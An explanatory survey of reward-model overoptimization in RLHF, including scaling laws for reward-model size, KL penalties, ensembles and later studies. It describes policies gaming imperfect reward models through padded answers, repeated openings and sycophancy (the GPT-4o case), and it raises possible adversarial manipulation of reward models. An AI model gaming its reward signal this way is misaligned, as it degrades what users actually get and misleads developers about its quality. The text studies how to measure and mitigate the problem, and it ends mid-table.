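# Larger reward models and reward-model ensembles as defenses against overoptimization

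## What overoptimization is and how it is measured

Overoptimization is a failure in training language models in which the score used for training keeps rising while the model's answers stop improving and then get worse. The score comes from a second model, the reward model, and stands in for human judgment. Developers often train a model to raise this score, which improves the answers for a while, but the decline can begin if training continues. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Researchers have tried to delay or soften the decline by using a larger reward model, and by using several reward models and lowering the score when they disagree.

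The language model that developers are optimizing is called the "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From comparisons to a score

RLHF usually starts with people comparing outputs rather than grading them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labelers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They took a language model that could already write summaries, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained the model to predict the labelers' choices.

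The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the numbers to the choices. If the reward model gives answers A and B to prompt x the scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Equal scores give P = 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training lowers the average of −log P over the choices that labelers made, so a pair in which the preferred answer leads by 1 adds a loss of 0.31, and a pair in which it trails by 1 adds 1.31. Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding 5 to every score would not change P. A raw reward therefore has no meaning on its own, and rewards from two models must be put on a common scale before they can be compared.

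A reward model is only a proxy for the labelers because, according to Stiennon and colleagues, it has limited capacity and was trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. Their own reward model was visibly biased toward longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher in fewer than two-thirds of cases, while human judges chose it about 76% of the time. Such errors do little damage on ordinary summaries, but they matter when an optimizer searches for the highest-scoring answers, because the search leads toward answers that the reward model overrates.

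### Optimizing the policy

The simplest optimizer is best-of-n, which samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in most of the older experiments, trains the policy instead. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the whole answer, and PPO adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of answers that scored better than expected. This process repeats thousands of times.

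To compare light optimization with heavy optimization, researchers need to know how far the policy has moved from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and an optimized policy π it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), over answers y drawn from π

with a further average over prompts x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that has not changed has a divergence of zero; one whose answers are all ten times as probable as they used to be has a divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats. Many plots use the square root of the KL divergence, written d.

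For best-of-n there is a formula that needs only n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the starting policy, give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the starting policy's answers that score below it. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1 when n is large. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Ten samples give 1.4 nats, 1,000 give about 5.9, 12,500 about 8.4 and 60,000 about 10.0. The computation required grows much faster than the divergence. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) stopped at 12,500 because generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours of GPU time.

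*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, though many papers have treated it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most return the good output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is small when the policy is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in n draws. That condition should usually hold for answers of a paragraph or more, but it will not hold for one-word answers.

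PPO has no such formula, and researchers estimate its divergence from the probabilities that the two policies assign to sampled answers. Developers often put the same quantity into the reward itself. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the policy maximizes

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where β sets the strength of this KL penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model trained. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies token by token.

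A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting model, but it does not correct the reward model's errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early in their experiments, and that true quality at a given divergence was no better with it than without it. They warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. According to the theoretical analysis in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the penalty offers no guarantee when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that on rare occasions it overestimates an answer by an enormous amount. Some policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

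KL divergence is a useful measure of optimization only within one method. PPO uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so 10 nats with PPO is not the same amount of optimization as 10 nats with best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues had already noticed that the two methods gave summaries of similar quality at equal average reward, even though PPO had diverged further.

### The rise and the fall

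Stiennon and colleagues also measured the decline using human judgments. They trained PPO policies with different KL penalties against an earlier version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Under light optimization, the summaries improved. Under heavier optimization, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anticorrelated with them.

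The same pattern appears in newer models and with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) covers training against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader checks one by one. In a medical run, the score from a separate reference grader peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the score being optimized kept rising to 72%. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds the same problem in RLHF, in direct preference optimization (which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model), and in selection among finished answers.

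Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy has become better at earning the proxy's score, even on fresh prompts, but the score no longer tracks what users want. Scoring held-out prompts with the same reward model would therefore not reveal overoptimization.

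Lambert's example of overoptimization in a deployed product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later, after the model started endorsing nearly anything users told it. During training, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the main rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good and trial users preferred the new version, though some expert testers said it felt off. Nobody measured a full curve of quality against optimization, so the example doesn't show where quality peaked.

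### A model in place of the labelers

Drawing such a curve with people is expensive. Each point needs many judgments, because the differences are often small, and fitting a trend needs many points for every reward model under study. Gao and colleagues got around the cost by letting a large reward model play the part of the humans. They called it the gold reward model. The procedure runs like this:

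1. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, and the gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters in the original study, scores both.
2. The answer with the higher gold score counts as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 of these comparisons and kept a tenth aside for testing.
3. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, train on the labels as though people had supplied them. These are the proxy reward models.
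4. Best-of-n or PPO optimizes the policy against one proxy, with no access to the gold scores.
5. The gold reward model scores the resulting answers, and the researchers plot its score and the proxy's against KL divergence.

Because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0. They also rescaled the gold scores to unit variance and recalibrated the proxies against the gold model's preferences. The gold model is deliberately much larger than the proxies. Coste and colleagues explain that this imitates reality, where human preferences are too complicated for a network of limited size to capture.

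Later studies kept the design but changed the model sizes and the label noise. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some runs, reversed a quarter of the labels, since human annotators often disagree about that much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For their noisy runs, they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which made a third of the labels differ from the noiseless ones.

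An obvious weakness of this setup is that the gold reward model is itself a trained model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of stories that Reddit users had voted on. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote those stories, so the result doesn't show how well the model judges the unusual text that a heavily optimized policy produces. Gao and colleagues also point out that their setup measures the distance between the proxy and the labels, but not the distance between the labels and what people actually want. If the gold and proxy models make the same errors, neither curve will show them, and the true decline could come sooner than the plot suggests. The setup is more reliable for comparing proxies under the same gold model than for estimating how much optimization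 is safe in a real product.

### Four outcomes that can disagree

Studies use different measures to show that a method reduces overoptimization. The peak gold score is the highest gold score the policy reaches during optimization. The KL at the peak is the divergence at that point, and a higher value means the policy can be optimized further before the gold score declines. The proxy–gold gap is the proxy score minus the gold score on the common scale. The final gold score is the score at the end of a fixed budget, such as the 12,500 samples or 3,000 PPO steps that Coste and colleagues allowed. Aouad and colleagues instead report the peak gold score over a range of n up to 8,192.

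An example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters. Suppose researchers optimize a policy up to 8 nats against an original reward model and against two altered versions of it.

| Reward model | Gold at 2 nats | Gold at 4 nats | Gold at 6 nats | Gold at 8 nats | Proxy at 8 nats | Gap at 8 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Version A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
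| Version B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Version A moves the gold score's peak from 4 nats to 6 without raising it, and lifts the final gold score from 0.5 to 0.8. The gap between the proxy and gold scores still widens slightly, because the proxy score rises even more. Version B raises the peak from 0.9 to 1.2 without moving it, but lowers the final gold score. Someone who could see the gold score and stop at the peak would choose version B. Nobody can see the gold score outside a synthetic experiment, and a developer who expects to overshoot the peak would do better with version A.

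Peak and final scores can also rank reward models differently in real experiments. Raychev and colleagues trained policies against generative reward models, which are judges that write a verdict on two answers instead of outputting a number. They rated the policies with Elo, a scale computed from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. The policy trained against their specially trained judge peaked at 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against an off-the-shelf judge of the same size peaked lower but was at 542 at that step.

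### Two remedies and a moving target

A larger reward model should approximate the labels more closely and so leave fewer errors for the optimizer to exploit, but it requires a larger pretrained model. The reward models in an ensemble can share one pretrained model, and then the extra compute goes mostly to repeated fine-tuning, which Coste and colleagues say takes relatively little. An ensemble depends on its members making different mistakes. If only one of them overrates an answer, the others' lower scores can hold the reward down.

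Either a larger reward model or an ensemble might seem effective in an experiment that keeps the policy at one size, but developers also enlarge their policies. A larger policy might exploit the reward model's errors with less optimization, so a reward model that was large enough for the old policy might be too small for the new one. The larger policy might also start from better answers and have less to gain from the reward model.

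## How reward-model size shifts the peak: the 2022 scaling study

The main early evidence that a larger reward model delays overoptimization comes from a study by Gao and colleagues, which OpenAI published in October 2022. They used labels from a gold reward model to train proxy reward models of different sizes, then measured where the gold score peaked for each one.

The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in all of these runs, and each proxy trained on 90,000 comparisons. Both the policy and the proxies were versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The setup copied InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow written instructions. Before any optimization, the policy learned to imitate human-written answers in two passes over them. PPO then ran without a KL penalty, so the reward did not penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point.

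Besides the proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, the team trained two smaller ones. It left them out of the analysis because their accuracy was close to chance and their results did not fit the trend. The trends therefore apply only to reward models that learned something useful from the comparisons.

With larger proxies the gold score rose higher before it fell, and the fall began at a greater KL divergence.

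The averages are smooth, but individual prompts are not. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with answers chosen by best-of-n against a 12-million-parameter proxy:

| Samples (n) | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
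| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the usual answer to the riddle, a sponge. Drawing more samples produced answers with higher proxy scores, but most of them had lower gold scores. The gold model also scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, so its scores are far from perfect. The trends that follow appear only after averaging over many prompts.

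### Two curves for the gold score

Gao and colleagues found that a formula with two coefficients could describe each curve. If R is the gold score, with the starting policy at zero, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, the bracket is the average gain in gold score per unit of d. Under best-of-n, it starts at α and shrinks by β with each unit of d. Under PPO, it shrinks by β only when d grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), so it falls much more slowly.

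The team found these formulas by trial and error. The PPO formula's slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, so it probably does not hold for very light optimization. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but that version predicted the later part of the curve substantially worse. The team also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), which needs a third coefficient. The best fits had small values of γ, which make the power law almost the same curve as the logarithmic formula, so using the simpler formula sacrificed little accuracy.

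For best-of-n, both α and β change with the size of the proxy. For PPO, one value of α worked for every proxy, and only β changed, falling as the proxies grew. These trends are approximately logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in parameters between 3 million and 3 billion changes a coefficient by roughly the same amount.

Because α is constant for PPO, the fitted curves for all the proxies meet at 1 nat, where d is 1, log d is zero, and R equals α whatever the value of β. A larger reward model improves the gold score only beyond that point. Someone who planned to optimize very lightly would therefore gain little from a larger reward model, if the formula is accurate at such small values of d.

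Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula predicted the new part of the curve well, which is better evidence than a good fit to existing data. However, the extension is smaller than the sample counts suggest, because d rises only from about 2.4 to 3.2. The PPO test was weaker because the team chose the formula after seeing the whole data set, then fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked them against the rest. In both tests, the team extrapolated to more optimization against proxies it had already trained and did not predict the coefficients of a proxy of a new size.

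The study calculated the best-of-n divergences with a formula that Beirami and colleagues showed to be an upper bound, so the reported divergence at which a best-of-n curve peaks may be somewhat too high. The advance test still holds, because the gold score followed the predicted curve as a function of n.

Because divergence values for PPO and best-of-n are not comparable, the team also plotted gold score against proxy score, which brings the two curves much closer together. PPO at first needs a larger increase in proxy score for the same improvement in gold score, but it peaks at a higher gold score than best-of-n.

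### Where the peaks lie

Each peak is the point at which the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd, and

d* = α/2β

R* = α²/4β

where d* is the position of the peak and R* its height. (The study's caption for its plot of predicted peak scores prints α/2β, which is the position rather than the height.)

For PPO, R = αd − βd log d, and the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d* = α/β − 1, so

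d* = exp(α/β − 1)

R* = βd*

Substituting log d* into the formula reduces the bracket to β and gives the height of the peak. In both cases the KL divergence at the peak is the square of d*.

The next table uses invented coefficients to show what a lower β does. It holds α at 1 for both optimizers, although in the real fits α also changed with reward-model size under best-of-n.

| Optimizer | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Peak gold score |
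|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| Best-of-n | 0.3 | 1.67 | 2.8 | 0.83 |
| PPO | 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| PPO | 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |

The same one-quarter reduction in β moves the best-of-n peak from 1.6 to 2.8 nats, or from about 12 samples to about 43. It moves the PPO peak from about 20 nats to about 106.

The difference comes from the logarithm in the PPO formula. The PPO peak occurs where β log d = α − β, so d = exp(α/β − 1) and the KL divergence, d², is exp(2α/β − 2). Because β is in the exponent, a small reduction in β can move the peak a long way. Near β = 0.4 in this example, each 1% reduction in β raises the KL divergence at the peak by about 5%. For best-of-n, the increase is 2% whatever the coefficients.

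Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A fivefold increase in KL divergence therefore takes only about 2.3 times as many steps. In the example, a small change in one coefficient would let the policy train that much longer before its gold score peaked, and the peak would be about 1.7 times as high.

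The reward model with the lower β also does better at a fixed stopping point. If a developer trains to 106 nats, the gold score is at its peak of 3.09 with β = 0.3, but with β = 0.4 it has fallen from a peak of 1.79 to 0.69. The advantage would be smaller, 3.09 against 1.79, if the developer could stop each run at its peak.

In each formula, overshooting the peak's KL divergence by a given multiple loses the same fraction of the peak gold score whatever the coefficients, and so whatever the size of the reward model. At twice the peak's divergence, the PPO formula gives 92% of the peak score and the best-of-n formula gives 83%. At four times, they give 61% and zero. A larger reward model helps by moving the peak to a higher KL divergence, so a given amount of training is less likely to pass it.

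The exponent also magnifies mistakes in estimating β. If the true value in the example is 0.4, an estimate of 0.38 puts the predicted peak at 26 nats instead of 20, and an estimate of 0.42 puts it at 16. A forecast of when to stop can therefore be inaccurate even if β follows a smooth trend.

### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues suggested interpreting the two coefficients with a classification of Goodhart effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018.

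In what the classification calls regressional Goodhart, the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If the gold score and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, with averages of zero, the expected gold score of an answer is

proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

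Suppose the gold score has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25. An answer with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected gold score of 1.6, and an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of 2.4. The gap between the two scores widens from 0.4 to 0.6. Noise of this kind can make the gains from optimization smaller than the proxy score indicates, but it can't make further optimization lower the expected gold score.

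The team linked this effect to α. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, and the linear part of the gold score grows as αd. The difference between the slopes can be interpreted as the amount of optimization that goes into selecting noise.

The team suggested that the decline comes instead from extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that held for ordinary answers breaks down for unusual ones. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which could be true of every answer in its training data but false of the very long answers that an optimized policy produces. OpenAI had seen this in other experiments in the same setting, where optimized policies gave very long answers even to questions that called for short ones. As the policy moves further from its starting point, more of its answers fall outside the range that the reward model learned from, and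 the β term grows. On this reading, a larger proxy has a smaller β because its judgments stay more accurate on unfamiliar answers, which is why the team described the smooth fall in β as a smooth improvement in robustness.

This interpretation is plausible, but the study didn't test it separately. Nobody compared α and β with measurements of how noisy each proxy was, or of how its accuracy changed on answers from heavily optimized policies. The coefficients also depend on the optimizer. With the same series of proxies, α varied with size under best-of-n but stayed constant under PPO, so it can't be a property of the reward model alone.

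In an online discussion that Gao started as leogao, one reader doubted that the Goodhart effects would separate so neatly into two terms. The reply was that some of the noise effect can be cleanly separated, but the rest is "a bit blurry". The version of the paper that Gao and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference in 2023 keeps the interpretation of α but omits the passage that attributes β to extremal Goodhart.

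The other two categories in the classification are causal and adversarial Goodhart. Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like noise in their data. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy manipulates the reward model. The team thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the fitted laws might break down for models that could.

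Their reading also leads to a prediction about collecting fresh labels. Developers can retrain the reward model on answers from the current policy and then continue optimizing. Suppose they do this in k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, that the coefficients stay the same in every round, and that the distances add up. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

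The extra gain, βd log k, comes entirely from the β term, so under these assumptions fresh labels would reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but leave the damage from noise unchanged. The assumptions can't hold indefinitely, because they also imply that ten rounds would multiply the peak gold score by ten. The team expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short, and did not run the experiment.

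### How much data a larger reward model needs

A developer with a limited budget can spend it on a larger reward model or on more comparison data. Gao and colleagues tested every combination of proxy size and data size under best-of-n, and varied the amount of data for a 12-million-parameter proxy under PPO. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

Reward models of every size learned almost nothing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Their loss on held-out comparisons stayed close to 0.693, the loss of a model that gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. Optimizing against them barely improved the gold score. Above that threshold, all the models improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

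One possible explanation was that the small data sets gave too few training steps. The team checked this by training for four passes instead of one on 2,000 comparisons. The average loss went from 0.686 to 0.684, and the gold score did not change. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons took the same number of steps but lowered the loss to 0.655 and substantially improved the gold score, so the models needed new comparisons rather than more training on old ones.

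Surprisingly, the larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, even though larger pretrained models usually need fewer examples to learn a task. The result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, and the team said it might be specific to this setup. The 2,000 figure also comes from noise-free labels, and a reward model trained on human labelers' choices would probably need more comparisons to pass the threshold.

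The coefficients α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy reward model. The team gave no formula for how they depend on the amount of data, though Aouad and colleagues proposed one for the peak gold score in 2026.

Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. To test this, they plotted each proxy's loss against the gold score that best-of-n reached with it at n = 1,000. They described the result as weak evidence for the hypothesis.

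If the hypothesis held generally, a developer could compare the benefits of a larger reward model and a larger data set by measuring held-out loss, which takes far less compute than running a full optimization for each. The evidence covers one family of models with one training method, at a single amount of optimization. It can't safely be extended to other kinds of reward models, since Raychev and colleagues found in 2026 that policies trained against generative judges with higher held-out accuracy were often worse.

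### The KL penalty as early stopping

In the study, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. The team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, varying the strength of the penalty between runs. The gold scores from all the runs fell on the same curve when plotted against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it.

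At a given divergence, the policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores, so the penalty widened the proxy–gold gap. The team then set the penalty to zero in all the other PPO experiments.

It is strange that two policies could be at the same distance from the starting point and have the same gold score, yet differ in proxy score. One guess, given in reply to a reader's question, was that a run with a strong penalty takes many more steps to reach a given divergence, and the policy may exploit the proxy further during those extra steps. The reader also argued that the equivalence with early stopping should fail if the proxy almost matched the gold model, because a higher proxy score at the same divergence would then have to mean a higher gold score too. Another possibility raised in the reply was that the extra proxy score comes only from exploitation and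 would disappear as the reward model improved. The experiment used only one proxy size, so it can't settle the question.

PPO itself also discourages the policy from moving far from its recent version at each update, so the policy diverges more slowly from the starting policy. This restraint seemed to produce less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, and the team did not know why.

Gao and colleagues were less confident in the penalty result than in their other results. They had seen the same behavior in other environments, but also some evidence that it did not appear with other training settings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contradicts the penalty result, stating that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though the policy may need more steps to reach that divergence.

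Later experiments suggest that how a penalty is applied matters. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty improved steadily in gold score only while they stayed close to the starting policy. A method that instead kept the policy to the kind of answers in the reward model's training data avoided overoptimization at larger divergences. This fits the idea that answers unlike the training data cause the decline in gold score, because distance from the starting policy only roughly indicates how much answers differ from that data.

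*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a fixed KL penalty with one that weakened from one stage of training to the next, and the weakening penalty did notably better. Penalizing distance from a more recent policy, rather than the original one, did better still. The 2022 measurement concerned fixed penalties around the original policy, so these results don't overturn it, but they make it unsafe to conclude that a KL penalty can never do more than early stopping.

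### How far the 2022 results reach

The study used one environment. Gao and colleagues reported visually similar results on WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions, but did not publish a full analysis. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found a similar decline in direct preference optimization and related methods, often before the policy had completed one pass through the data set. This supports the general shape of the curve, but these methods have no separate reward model, so they can't be used to test the effect of reward-model size. Raychev and colleagues provide more direct evidence on size, since larger judges generally improved the policies in their experiments too.

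The team used mostly default PPO settings and acknowledged that other settings might produce different trends. They also tested only two policy sizes, and the peak came at almost the same KL divergence for both.

The proxy score was harder to predict than the gold score. Under best-of-n it looked nearly linear in d, but it curved slightly and a linear fit worked poorly. For both optimizers, curves fitted to light optimization underestimated the proxy score under heavy optimization. This limits the practical use of the laws, because the proxy score is the one developers can see. A reliable formula for it would help them work out how far a run had gone toward the peak.

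The study compared only single reward models, not ensembles. In the online discussion, a reader asked whether ten reward models of 10 million parameters each would do better than one of 100 million. The person who replied guessed that ten models trained in the ordinary way on different splits of the data would do "a lot worse", but had run few ensemble experiments and thought a cleverer combination might work.

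In the 2023 version, Gao and colleagues add that a synthetic setup gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. The largest proxy had 3 billion parameters and the gold model 6 billion, and both used the GPT-3 architecture. Models that similar are likely to share some mistakes, so some of the largest proxies' apparent advantage may come from their resemblance to the gold model and would not carry over to a reward model trained on human judgments.

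## Later tests of larger reward models

Since the 2022 study, some researchers have varied reward-model size in newer model families, including with generative reward models. Others have evaluated the resulting policies with human raters or outside benchmarks. In most of these tests, a larger reward model still produced a better policy, but few show whether it also delayed the decline in quality caused by overoptimization.

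### Judges that write a verdict

Raychev and colleagues ran the most direct test of how size affects generative reward models. Every model in the experiment came from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. The task was creative writing, which has no correct answer to check.

Their 32-billion-parameter gold judge learned from Reddit votes on 21,000 pairs of stories. It then labeled about 22,000 pairs, which were used to train proxy judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each size had two kinds of proxy. An answer-only judge writes just "A" or "B", and learned by imitating the gold labels. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and learned through GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

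The policies were trained with online direct preference optimization (online DPO). The current policy writes two stories for each prompt, and the proxy judge reads the pair in both orders and picks the better story. If the two verdicts cancel out, the pair is dropped. Otherwise, the update raises the probability of the chosen story relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference policy. The updated policy then writes the next pairs.

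Every ten training steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold judge compared stories from different policies and steps, and Raychev and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The zero point depends on which policies are included, so the ratings below can't be compared with the 803 and 501 quoted earlier, which came from a separate set of comparisons.

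### Judges larger than the policy

With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, answer-only judges kept improving the result even when they were larger than the policy. For each run, the table gives the average gold rating of the five best checkpoints and the highest gold rating reached. The figures for the 4B reasoning judge are approximate because they come from the reported gap between the two kinds of judge.

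| Judge size | Answer-only, best five | Answer-only, peak | Reasoning, best five | Reasoning, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1467 | 1488 | about 1326 | about 1353 |
| 8B | 1513 | 1549 | 1488 | 1507 |
| 14B | 1630 | 1719 | 1437 | 1451 |

The gap between 1467 and 1630 means the gold judge would prefer the policy trained with the 14B judge about 72% of the time. Reasoning judges also improved greatly from 4B to 8B, but the 14B one did slightly worse than the 8B. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the reversal could be due to chance.

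These results show more about the height of the peak than about its timing. With the three answer-only judges, the gold rating peaked at steps 420, 460 and 430, but the runs lasted only about 460 steps, which is too short to show whether a larger answer-only judge delays the decline. The results with reasoning judges hint that a larger judge might delay it. The gold rating peaked around step 320 and then fell with the 4B judge, but peaked at steps 460 and 440 with the 8B and 14B judges. Raychev and colleagues did not draw conclusions about the KL divergence at these peaks because they could not fully reconstruct how the saved values had been processed.

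They also modeled Elo as a linear function of the logarithms of judge size and policy size. For the best-five rating, each doubling of judge size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. The fit explained 95% of the variation among the runs used to fit it, but the three coefficients for each kind of judge were estimated from only eight configurations. The difference between 136 and 116 can't be attributed to reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods.

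The gains from each increase in judge size are much less regular than the fitted slope of 136 Elo per doubling implies. Doubling the answer-only judge from 4B to 8B added 46 Elo, while going from 8B to 14B, less than a doubling, added 117. The average from 4B to 14B is about 90 Elo per doubling, so steeper gains among the smallest judges probably account for much of the fitted slope.

A more serious concern is that the gold judge comes from the same model family as the proxies, so some of the larger proxies' advantage could come from resembling it, as in the 2022 study. High ratings also hid an obvious fault. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of stories from the best checkpoint of the 4B policy trained with the 4B answer-only judge had the same opening line. A judge that sees two stories at a time cannot detect that nearly every other story starts the same way. No person or other judge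 compared the creative-writing policies trained with judges of different sizes, so the size result depends entirely on the gold judge.

### Results with other evaluators

Studies that don't use a gold model from the same family provide a useful check. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, describes training one 7B policy against ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models of 7B to 72B. The main measure was ArenaHard, a benchmark in which another language model grades answers to difficult user requests. Such graders tend to favor long, heavily formatted answers, so the report also includes a score with style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting.

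The largest reward model gave the best style-controlled score. With the 7B reward model, the score depended heavily on whether the style adjustment was applied, because the training curves showed that the policy was raising its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. This matches the length example that Gao and colleagues gave for the decline. The policy trained with the 72B model was also about 3% more accurate on competition mathematics problems. The choice of reward model changed programming results by less than 1%.

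Training against the 7B reward model also tended to collapse. The team could prolong it by averaging the loss over whole answers instead of individual tokens, and by squeezing the rewards into the range from −1 to 1:

| Training with the 7B reward model | Best step before collapse | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Loss averaged over answers | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
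| Rewards also squeezed | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The last change allowed 400 more steps and raised the ordinary score by two points, but the style-controlled score fell slightly, so by that measure the extra training improved only style. With the 72B reward model, training was stable without a KL penalty or either of these changes, and leaving them out made little difference to the scores. But that test used a different and much stronger policy, so the contrast can't be attributed to the reward model's size alone.

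In *RewardDance*, a ByteDance study of image and video generation, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each model is given two images and asked whether one is better than the other, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes". They used each reward model to train two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and Seedream-3.0, and human raters checked whether the resulting images contained what the prompt described. They also tested the reward models on pairs held out from their own training data and on pairs from outside benchmarks.

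| Reward model | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on outside pairs | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream-3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
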